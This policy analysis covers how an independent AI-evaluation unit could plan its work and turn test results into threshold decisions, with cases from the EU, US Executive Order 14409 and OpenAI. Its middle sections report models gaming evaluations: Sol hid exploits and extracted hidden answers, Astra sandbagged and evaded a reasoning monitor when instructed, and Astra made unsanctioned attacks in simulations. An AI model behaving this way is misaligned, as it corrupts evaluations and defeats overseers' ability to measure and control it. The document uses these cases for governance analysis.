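1. **Purpose.** The Unit tests AI models, studies the harm they could cause and advises the Council. Only the Council sets thresholds and decides how much risk to accept.
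2. **Questions.** The Unit tests for harm that could kill 50 people or cost $1 billion. It may study other serious harms. The Council may ask questions but may not direct the methods or the answers.
3. **Own initiative.** The Unit may start a study or issue a warning without permission. It reserves a fifth of its budget for this work.
4. **Access.** Developers give the Unit access to every model above the compute threshold, including models in internal use and versions without safeguards. They do so at least 30 days before release and report serious incidents within three days.
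5. **Unfinished tests.** The Unit may extend a review once, by 15 days. It then lists the tests it did not finish.
6. **Money.** A compulsory levy on large developers pays for testing, and taxes pay for work on definitions and standards. The legislature fixes the budget for five years.
7. **Director.** The Council nominates the Director, and the legislature confirms the choice for one six-year term. The Council may remove the Director only for misconduct, incapacity or serious neglect, and must publish its reasons. If the post stays empty for 120 days, the Committee names an acting Director.
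8. **Committee.** Twelve outside experts review the Unit's work and sign its formal advice. They serve staggered four-year terms with the same protection as the Director. The Council appoints six, and the national science academy appoints six.
9. **Interests.** Staff and members publish their ties to developers. Nobody with a current job, contract or shares at a developer may run tests, sign findings or vote. Nobody who left a developer within the past two years may sign findings or vote, or test that developer's models.
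10. **Publication.** The Unit publishes each report within 30 days of giving it to the Council. It may withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but it publishes a summary and the reason. An independent judge settles disputes.
11. **Reply.** The Council answers advice on a model within 14 days and advice on a threshold within 60, even if it changes nothing. It states whether it disputes the evidence or accepts the evidence and makes a different choice.
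12. **Review.** The legislature's audit office reviews the Unit every three years. Another laboratory repeats at least one evaluation a year, and outside specialists inspect the Unit's security every year. All three publish their findings, apart from details that would help an attacker.

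## Setting the work plan

Under the model mandate, a unit may test models, study risks and issue warnings, but its staff can't do all of that at once. The work plan sets out what they do first and how much time they spend on each task.

### Who can put a question on the agenda

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, has only a weak right to choose its own questions. In its original form, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021) let the group start work on its own initiative only if the Commission department in charge agreed. The department also had to approve the group's work programme, a power that an earlier mandate, *Article 4 Functioning*, had given to the Commission's President. The European Parliament and the member states could not put questions to the group directly, but the Commission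 could pass on issues they considered important.

The European Commission's *From questions to answers* (2019) put the Commission's scientific advisers in a similar position. They could recommend that the Commission consult them on an issue, but then had to wait for a formal request. The AI Office was a little more open in November 2026, when it invited the EU's AI panel to suggest topics, though only for discussion with the Office.

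An AI unit's questions can come from the council, from the unit itself or from outsiders, such as legislators, researchers and developers. Things go wrong when only one of them has access to the agenda:

- **Only the council:** the answers are useful to the council, but awkward questions go unasked. A minister who has promised to attract AI companies may never ask whether a threshold is too lax.
- **Only the unit:** staff tend to study what they know how to measure. They might spend years refining estimates of how much models help attackers (u in the worked example above) while the council needs to know how many attackers there are.
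- **Only outsiders:** the best-organised group fills the agenda, and that will often be the developers. They already have some of this power, since a company that submits a model for testing commits the unit to a month of work.

The council, the unit and outsiders should all be able to propose questions, but with different rights. The unit should answer the council's questions by a fixed date, provided the council states which decision each one is for. The unit has a fifth of its budget for its own questions. Outsiders can submit proposals, and the unit can publish a quarterly list of them, saying whether it accepted each one and briefly why. A legislative committee could also have the right to insist on, say, two questions a year.

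### The EU's Ethics Advice Mechanism

The EGE belongs to the EU's Ethics Advice Mechanism, in which one group gathers the knowledge and another writes the recommendations. The process has five steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks for advice, or the EGE works on its own initiative.
2. **Scoping.** The secretariat, which the Commission provides, works with colleagues to define exactly what they need.
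3. **Knowledge-gathering.** A separate EU-funded project, SAEGE, collects and analyses the evidence.
4. **Drafting.** The EGE considers this material and writes the recommendations, by consensus if it can. Under the 2021 decision, members who vote against the text or abstain may attach their reasons.
5. **Delivery.** The EGE publishes the advice and sends it to the Commission.

SAEGE's work includes literature reviews, consultations with experts and a system for spotting future ethical problems, according to CORDIS's *Guiding EU policy through ethical insight*. The EGE could hardly do this itself, because it has only up to 15 members, all unpaid. The 2021 decision requires them to meet on at least 12 working days a year. For 15 members, that minimum comes to 180 days of work a year, which is less than one full-time employee provides.

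The division of labour predates SAEGE. Academia Europaea's *Defending democracy in Europe* describes how a team of five in Cardiff reviewed the literature for the EGE's 2024 statement on threats to democracy. The same team had reviewed the literature for an earlier EGE opinion on democracy.

This arrangement resembles the one in the model mandate, with SAEGE in place of the unit's staff and the EGE in place of its committee. If the evidence and recommendations come out as separate documents, readers can see where the recommendations go beyond the evidence. The separation from the Commission is weaker, because the Commission sets the scope and time limit of each request to the EGE, and SAEGE supplies evidence at the Commission's request.

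Speakers at a webinar agreed that clarifying the question is often the most important part of giving advice, according to the mechanism's summary of 25 November 2026, *From Ethical Analysis to Policy Impact*. The EGE's vice-chair, Nils-Eric Sahlin, recommended starting by asking policymakers precisely what they need. An AI council might begin with "Is this model safe?" and end up with "Does it raise attackers' chances of success by more than a fifth?", which a unit can test.

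#### The November 2026 advice on AI

On 16 November 2026 the EGE and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argued that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. Lower-risk uses of AI could go ahead faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing and human oversight. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them.

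The paper gives advice about direction, but its abstract doesn't define "highly autonomous", so a technical unit would still have to turn the phrase into a testable threshold.

The abstract also gives no date for the request, so the publication date alone doesn't show how long the work took. The 2021 decision allows the EGE to issue a statement when a full opinion would take too long, and a full opinion can follow if necessary.

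The Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism, which also separates evidence from recommendations, gives a better idea of how long such work takes. In July 2023, the EU's commissioners asked it about the use of AI in science. SAPEA, a group of European academies, published the evidence review, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), the following April. Nine months is quick for a broad review of evidence, but AI models can change a great deal in that time.

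### How quickly thresholds go out of date

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast they improve. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80% success rate.

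The growth between two reviews is:

growth = 2^(time between reviews / doubling time)

The length doubles every four months, so it grows 8-fold (2 × 2 × 2) between annual reviews and 64-fold over the two-year term that the European Commission (2025) set for members of its AI panel.

The doubling time is uncertain, though. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days for the period since 2024 but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The choice makes an enormous difference over long periods:

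| Doubling time | Growth in 30 days | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.3-fold | 17-fold | 290-fold | 1.5 million-fold |
| 4 months | 1.2-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold | 33,000-fold |
| 196 days | 1.1-fold | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | 640-fold |

The last column shows how little a council can know about the models that a five-year threshold will cover. It is not a forecast, because the trend could easily slow down or break within five years.

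Measurement errors matter less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. If results double every four months, models make up that difference in about six weeks. A bigger problem is that METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by May. The trend may have continued since then, but METR needs longer tasks to check.

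An 8-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean 8 times the danger. A model that can work for longer on software may be no better at helping someone make a biological weapon. A well-founded capability threshold can stay correct while models improve. If a council has good reason to limit u to 1.2, better models will cross that limit more often. The limit needs to change when background conditions change, for example if attackers can download a capable open-weight model and so succeed more often without the new one.

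Compute thresholds need regular changes as training methods improve. Thresholds meant to cover only the few most advanced models do too, since after a year or two they may cover almost every new release.

#### Comparing review cycles with the testing window

Suppose five companies each release four models a year. The council would make 20 release decisions between reviews if reviews were yearly, as in California's SB 53, and 100 if they happened every five years, as they do for US air-quality limits. A mistake in the threshold could affect all of those decisions.

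The time a review takes adds to the problem. If the unit spends three months writing a review and the council takes two months to answer, the evidence is five months old when the new threshold takes effect. By the time the next annual review replaces that threshold, the evidence is 17 months old, and task length has grown 19-fold at the four-month doubling rate. With reviews every six months, and two months each for writing and answering, the oldest evidence would be 10 months old and the growth less than sixfold.

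Results from a 30-day testing window before release are still current when the window ends, because the length of the tasks that leading models can complete grows by only about a fifth in that time. But 30 days is too short to find out how many groups attempt an attack or how often they succeed. A unit therefore has to finish that work before the model arrives, or its testers will have only an old guess to compare their results with.

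### Four streams of work

Given these time limits, the unit could divide its work into four streams, each with a reserved share of staff time. These shares are starting points. The remaining 10% of staff time goes to management, security and other support.

| Stream | Trigger | Deadline | Product | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long studies | The yearly plan, or a gap found in a review | 6 to 12 months | A published study with estimates and their ranges | 35% |
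| Threshold reviews | Every six months, or sooner if task length has tripled | 60 days | Advice to keep, change or drop each threshold | 10% |
| Release tests | A developer submits a model | First finding in 16 days, full report in 30 | A test report and a list of unfinished tests | 35% |
| Urgent requests | A serious incident | First note in 3 days, full report in 30 | A provisional note, then a report | 10% |

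The long studies produce most of what the other streams use, such as threat models, uplift trials and new tests. They are also the easiest work to postpone, because nobody outside the unit notices when a study is five months late, so they need a reserved share more than the release tests do.

The extra trigger for threshold reviews guards against a sudden acceleration. If task length doubles every four months, it triples in a little over six months, so the ordinary schedule would be enough. If it doubles every 89 days, it triples in less than five months, which would bring the review forward. To know when the trigger applies, the unit needs tests that can still measure the best models.

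Release tests have an earlier deadline for a first finding because the model mandate gives the council 14 days to answer advice on a model. If the unit first reported on day 30, the answer could arrive two weeks after the release. A first finding on day 16 gives the council time to answer before the release, and the testers can use the last two weeks for tests that might change the result.

Most of the work for urgent requests has to happen before the incident. Staff need to already have security clearance, a secure place to work and a contact at each developer. In late 2026 Hungary asked for a team of independent evaluators vetted and cleared in advance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which draws on Politico's reporting. It also wanted a network of national contacts for cases where a developer loses control of a model.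 Finland and Estonia separately called for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents.

The three-day note should state what the unit knows, what it doesn't know and whether any threshold needs attention before the next review. Under the model mandate, developers would have three days to report an incident, so the council could have a first account within about a week. The unit should label the note as provisional. A fuller version can follow, as with the EGE's short statements.

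### A sample plan for a unit of 40

This twelve-month plan is illustrative. Of the 40 staff, 14 work on long studies, 4 on threshold reviews, 14 on release tests and 4 on urgent requests. The other 4 run the unit and its secure laboratory.

| Months | Long studies | Threshold reviews | Release tests | Urgent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Start three studies | Collect evidence, then begin the first review in month 3 | Test models as they arrive | Hold a drill with two developers |
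| 4–6 | Finish a first set of harder tests | Finish the review in month 4; the council answers by month 6 | Start using the harder tests | Repeat an old test |
| 7–9 | Publish the cyber uplift trial in month 8 | Begin the second review in month 9 | Test models as they arrive | Hold a second drill |
| 10–12 | Publish the study of attackers | Finish the review in month 10; the council answers by month 12 | Compare past findings with what users have since got models to do | Help to plan the next year |

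The three long studies are:

- an uplift trial for cyberattacks, which the council requested (6 staff)
- a study of how often attackers try and succeed without the newest models, which the unit chose (4 staff)
- a project to build harder tests, also the unit's choice (4 staff).

Eight people, the one-fifth of staff that the mandate reserves, therefore work on the unit's own questions. The cyber trial ends in month 8 so that the second review can use its results. If it ended in month 11, the results would go unused until the following spring.

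Twelve of the 14 release testers form three teams of four, and the other two maintain the software. The teams can handle three models at a time. The urgent-request staff can help them in quiet periods but must return within a day when an incident occurs.

Before the year starts, the council gives the unit a calendar of the decisions it expects to make, and the unit publishes a work plan with a date for each question. In month 7, the council and the unit compare the plan with how staff have spent their time. They can then move up to 10% of staff time between streams, as long as the unit keeps its fifth of the total.

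### Signs that the plan is failing

#### Release tests crowd out studies

If all five companies submit a model on the same day, testing them all takes 150 team-days. Three teams can supply only 90 in 30 days, but the 15-day extension raises that to 135, provided that the teams can share the work and no other model arrives. The unit would then list only a few tests as unfinished.

The unit could instead form two more teams with eight people from the long studies. If it did so every other month, the studies would lose 48 of their 168 staff-months, more than a quarter. The real loss would be larger, because a trial that stops for a month may have to recruit new volunteers.

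The unit should record these loans. If long studies get less than 90% of their reserved time over six months, the director should tell the council which results will be late and which threshold depends on them. The council can then pay for another testing team or accept the delay.

#### Reviews slip

If a review is three months late, task length will have grown by roughly another 70% at the four-month doubling rate. A single late review may be bad luck, but two in a row suggest that the unit has too few reviewers or that someone is delaying the reviews to avoid their findings.

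When a threshold's review is late, the old threshold should stay in force, because a law that made it expire would reward a developer for causing delay. Every release decision should carry a note that the review is overdue.

Reviews can also be on time but useless. If two successive reviews recommend no change and neither cites evidence newer than the review before it, the unit is probably treating reviews as a formality.

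#### Questions arrive after the decision

A council that clears a model on 1 March and asks about its dangers on 10 March is probably looking for a justification. The unit can detect this pattern by recording when the council asked each question, when the unit answered and when the council decided. The council is at fault for late questions, while late answers are either the unit's fault or a sign that it has too few staff.

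Some questions that arrive after a decision are legitimate, since a council may want to check whether the decision was right. The unit should answer them in the next threshold review and state on the first page that they were asked after the decision.

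## From test result to threshold decision

Even a test that finishes on time rarely settles a threshold decision by itself. Someone has to judge how far to trust the result, how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold, and what to do if nobody can tell. If the unit and the council wait for the results before deciding how to handle these questions, they will know which answers would let the model through, and that could bias their judgment.

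### The handover in six steps

1. The council and the unit agree the question and the decision rule before testing. They write down the threshold, how the testers will score each run, and what the council will do if the result is over the threshold, under it or too uncertain to tell.
2. The unit runs the test and logs every departure from the agreed method, such as a task that turned out to be broken.
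3. The unit reports the finding with its uncertainty. It gives the result under every scoring rule that a competent tester might have used, and the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.
4. The unit gives its advice in a separate document, which compares the options open to the council, such as full release, release to vetted customers or delay.
5. The council decides and publishes its reasons.
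6. The council records what would reopen the decision, such as a date, an incident or a new technique that gets more out of the model.

The same people can write the finding and the advice, as long as they finish the finding first. If the two are in separate documents, the council can accept the finding and reject the advice, and outsiders can see that it did so. The court in the first ozone case deferred to EPA partly because the agency's science committee had not clearly separated its findings from its advice. Separate documents also help with secrecy, because a finding about cyberattacks may contain details that would help an attacker, while the advice usually doesn't.

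Agreeing the rule in advance is the hardest step to do well, because models behave in ways that nobody planned for.

### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without its safety restrictions, along with access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. METR ran its usual software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time.

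Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column compares each result with a hypothetical threshold of 50 hours, above which a council would require stronger isolation while the company develops the model.

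| How testers treat cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under |
| As if those runs had never happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over, but very uncertain |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given | Over |

Sol is well below the threshold under the standard rule, where even the top of the interval is only 40 hours, but above it under the other two rules. The model and the test runs are the same in every row, so the difference in outcome comes from the scoring rule.

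METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The 270-hour figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

METR still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This reasoning is sensible, but it relies partly on scores that the developer supplied.

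OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. A government unit shouldn't sign an agreement that gives a developer that right.

### Who should choose the scoring rule

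Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has its own likely error. Counting them as failures tends to understate ability, because the model may have been able to solve the task honestly and only found a quicker way. Counting them as successes credits the model with long projects it never carried out. Discarding them avoids both problems but can remove the tasks the testers most need.

Whether it is worse to score cheating as a success or as a failure depends on the harm the threshold covers. If the threshold is meant to catch models that could automate research, a stolen answer is poor evidence of that ability, because real research has no answer key. For a threshold meant to catch models that could escape their controls, the cheating is evidence of the danger, and scoring it as a failure hides the most worrying result.

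The council should therefore state which harm the threshold is for. The unit can then propose a scoring rule for the council to approve before testing begins, as with the near misses in an uplift trial. If the council chose the rule alone, it might not notice how much depends on it.

OpenAI faced a similar choice when it tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology. Safety training makes Astra refuse some questions that it could probably answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore gives two scores, one of which counts refusals as successes, as a cautious upper limit. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% without this adjustment and 90% with it. OpenAI's warning level was 80%, so here too the result depended on the scoring rule. Across the four tests for the High level in biology, Astra exceeded the warning level on two without the adjustment and on three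 with it, and OpenAI treated the model as High.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, left refusals out of its scores. METR's standard rule tends to give a low estimate and OpenAI's adjustment a high one, and a careful tester could defend either.

METR had its standard rule before Sol arrived, so nobody can accuse it of picking one to suit the model. But a good rule can still break down when a model cheats this much. The agreement between the council and the unit needs a fallback for such cases:

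- If there is time, the unit closes the loopholes and repeats the affected tasks. It can also make the instructions clearer, since METR believes that their wording influences how often a model cheats.
- If reasonable scoring rules still put the model on different sides of the threshold, the unit reports that the result is uncertain and gives a probability.

### Acting on a probability

A council that doesn't know whether a model has crossed a threshold can make two mistakes. It can restrict a model that hasn't crossed (a false alarm), or it can allow one that has (a missed crossing). Let Cf be the loss from a false alarm, Cm the loss from a missed crossing, and p the probability that the model has crossed.

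- If the council acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cf.
- If it doesn't act, its expected cost is p × Cm.

Acting is at least as good when p × Cm is at least (1 − p) × Cf. Rearranging gives the rule:

act when p ≥ Cf / (Cf + Cm)

| Cost of a missed crossing compared with a false alarm | Act when p is at least |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 25% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

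The third row means that the council would accept nine needless restrictions to prevent one missed crossing. A council that can't quantify the harm of a missed crossing may find it easier to say how many needless restrictions it would accept to prevent one.

#### Applying the rule to Sol

Each of the three time horizons gives a rough value of p if METR's confidence intervals are read as showing where the true value probably lies, which is not strictly what they mean. On that reading, the chance that Sol's time horizon exceeds 50 hours is about 1% when cheating counts as failure, about 66% when testers discard the cheating, and close to 100% when cheating counts as success.

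Suppose the unit gives the three scoring rules weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, according to how well it thinks each one reflects the ability. Then p is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 1, or about 24%. A council that considers a missed crossing nine times as bad as a false alarm would act, while one that considers them equally bad would not. With weights of 95%, 4% and 1%, p would fall below 5% and neither council would act. METR's other evidence supports a lower value of p. The unit has to publish its weights, because they affect the decision as much as the test result does.

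#### Who supplies which number

The unit supplies the probability because it is an estimate, however rough. The council judges how bad a false alarm or a missed crossing would be, because that depends on how much weight it gives to a product delay, the good the product might have done and the harm from an attack. False alarms mostly hurt the developer and its customers, while a missed crossing can hurt anyone, so a company that decides alone has a motive to set its trigger too high.

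The unit should report the probability it believes. If it thinks p is 8% but reports 15% to be safe, a council with a 10% trigger will act even though 8% is below that trigger, because both bodies have added a margin for caution. The same thing can happen if the council tells the unit to use the cautious end of every range in the risk formula and also sets a low trigger.

A unit's probability estimate has to account for more than the confidence interval, because a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this. Astra was following instructions,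 so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbags by choice. Even so, a unit that reports "not crossed" should say how it checked for sandbagging.

#### Limits of the rule

The rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If the safeguards would prevent only half of it, only that half counts toward Cm. A ratio of 9 then becomes 4.5, and the trigger rises from 10% to about 18%.

It also treats the decision as a single choice, but the council usually has cheaper options. If monitoring a model costs a tenth as much as delaying it and prevents a third of the harm, monitoring is worthwhile once p reaches about 3%. When p is close to a trigger and the model hasn't been released, another week of testing may be the best option.

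### Two real chains of decision

The table compares the six steps with the US government's procedure for cyber risks and OpenAI's procedure for its own models, both of which lead from tests to a threshold decision.

| Step | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI and Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the rule first | Classified threshold | Published definition, with warning levels for automated tests |
| Run the test | Security agencies | OpenAI's staff and outside testers |
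| Report the finding | To developers "as appropriate" | To an internal advisory group, with a public summary |
| Advise separately | Not required | The advisory group makes a recommendation |
| Decide with reasons | Director of the NSA, with no duty to give reasons | The chief executive or a delegate, with published reasons |
| Record what would reopen it | No date or trigger | A general promise to review safeguards |

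### The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409

#### What the order's text says

The White House gave the work to several agencies, and the agencies listed vary from sentence to sentence. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA's director) must build the classified benchmark. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science assistant and the Commerce Department (through NIST's director).

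The order then states that "[s]uch a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", who consults the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. The list of those consulted no longer includes the Treasury or NIST. The government's civilian testing centre is part of NIST, so the centre's staff, who had already lost influence at the White House, have no named role in the determination.

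The order isn't entirely clear about what the director determines. Under the previous sentence of the order, the agencies must "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as a covered frontier model. On a literal reading, the director sets the threshold, and the order doesn't name anyone to decide whether a particular model has reached it. A later clause only lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model qualifies.

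Several commentators, including the Federation of American Scientists and the critic Christopher Koopman, assume that the director also judges individual models. Official summaries also differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* omits the Treasury from its list of agencies responsible for the benchmark, although the order names the Treasury first.

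On either reading, the NSA helps build the test and its director makes the main decision that follows. The agency may keep the two jobs apart internally, but the order does not require it to.

#### The case for secrecy and speed

A good test of hacking ability may use flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so publishing it would help attackers. Keeping the test secret also keeps its answers out of a model's training data. Astra's perfect score on the public test ExploitBench shows the problem. In one task, OpenAI gave it the description and patch for a flaw from 2023. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, so it recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in.

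The NSA also knows things that a civilian tester may not, such as what foreign hackers can already do and which systems would be most damaging to lose. A single official can decide faster than a committee, which matters when early access lasts at most 30 days. A wrong label also harms a developer less than it would under a licensing scheme, since the order doesn't let the government block a release.

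#### The critics' case

Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, replies that the scheme is less voluntary than it looks, because a developer can refuse to hand over a model but can't refuse the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that the label rests on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn how its model performed.

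Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the final determination. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, which makes mistakes harder to correct.

Secrecy is easy to justify for the test questions but much harder for the whole procedure. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical without giving attackers anything useful, and the NSA could describe in a few sentences the abilities that make a model "covered". It could also tell each developer its own result and publish a yearly count of designated models. The argument from speed applies to judgments about individual models but is weak for the threshold, because the director sets it only occasionally.

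#### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors between the developers and the deciding agencies. Universities and nonprofit organisations run these centres for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

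These centres have secure facilities, technical staff and existing contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services under the federal programme FedRAMP. The federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable.

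The proposal would make the assessors independent of developers, but not of the NSA, which belongs to the department that would choose and fund them. A centre that relies on defence contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's threshold is in the wrong place. Letting NIST choose the centre would help. The director could also be required to record in writing any departure from the centre's assessment and send the record to the congressional intelligence committees. This would be a classified version of the duty to give reasons, and it wouldn't slow urgent decisions much.

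### OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical

#### The procedure on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a chain that resembles the six steps in several ways:

1. Staff run automated tests with warning levels that they fixed in advance, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper tests by experts.
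3. Staff write a separate Safeguards Report on how severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse it.

The advance warning levels and the two reports are strengths. The main weakness is that the people who receive the advice control the advisers. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, and the members serve for only one year at a time. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

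#### What happened with Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

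OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. The Hugging Face break-in was also a reason for the slowdown. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical.

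OpenAI thus acted before it was sure, starting with reversible measures. This roughly matches the cost rule, but the company never gave a probability, and "cannot rule out" could mean 5% or 60%. It did publish part of the burden of a false alarm, reporting that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The evidence for the final finding was strong but mixed. In OpenAI's tests, experts supervised Astra without giving it any ideas. The model took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox, but the experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened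 targets.

Irregular's result matters because the first definition of Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI published it, but didn't explain in the system card's cyber assessment how it weighed the result against its own tests. Writing a separate finding with a stated probability would have forced someone to explain this.

#### Who made the finding

The public record doesn't show who made the Critical finding. The system card says only "we determined". For the release, it specifies that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the Framework, the group would normally have made the capability finding too, and it probably did. But outsiders can't tell whether its members disagreed or whether leadership had a say. OpenAI could settle this with almost no effort by publishing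 the group's finding, its date and any dissent.

The company also fell behind on writing its rules. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it in mid-August, when Astra was already under suspicion. The company had announced new security requirements by then, and they may have been good, but it wrote them while it had a valuable model waiting. Agreeing on the rule in advance is supposed to prevent that situation.

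The Framework is also vague about when to reopen a decision. It commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but doesn't define that evidence. When Britain's AISI reported in late September that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, no published rule determined whether OpenAI needed to make a new decision. A rule requiring one if the rate reached, say, 10% in any outside test would have settled the question.

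OpenAI used the Critical rating again on 5 November, for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model that only a few vetted customers could use at first. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity, so in this case an organisation outside OpenAI judged part of the evidence.

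### How the EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.1 of its safety and security chapter asks them to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The Code presumes that a larger company has met the measure if it divides them roughly like this:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
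|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
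| Assurance that the process is adequate | An internal audit head or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The rule on support and monitoring is the most useful for a threshold decision because it gives the company at least one senior person who monitors the risk and isn't also responsible for releasing the model. OpenAI's Framework has no equivalent rule for the Safety Advisory Group, so a head of research or product could sit on the group that recommends a release.

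Measure 8.1 still leaves the company to decide who finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and the executive who monitors the risk may report to the same chief executive who wants to release the model. A company could go further by having that executive sign the finding and send it to the board committee and the chief executive at the same time. The committee would then see the finding before anyone had decided what to do about it.

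## Does separation produce better-grounded thresholds?

Separate units, committees and boards all take time and money. Supporters of separation expect them to produce better-grounded thresholds, and outsiders can check whether they do.

### Five checks for a threshold

The three questions about grounding cover a threshold on the day someone adopts it: its evidence trail, its stated uncertainty and its value choice. Two more cover its later history and the advice behind it, which makes five checks:

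- Revision: when the evidence changed, did the council change the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it?
- Effect of advice: can a reader compare the technical advice with the decision and see what difference it made?

EPA's 2015 ozone limit would get at least a "partly" on all five. The best-known AI thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, do much worse.

### Where the compute thresholds came from

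The US figure came first, on 30 October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both numbers were provisional until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions. The order gave no reason for either, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls 10^26 arbitrary. It was plausibly chosen because no known model had been trained with that much compute, so the duty would fall only on the next generation. The lower figure, though, suggests that whoever chose it had a particular harm in mind. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished its rules.

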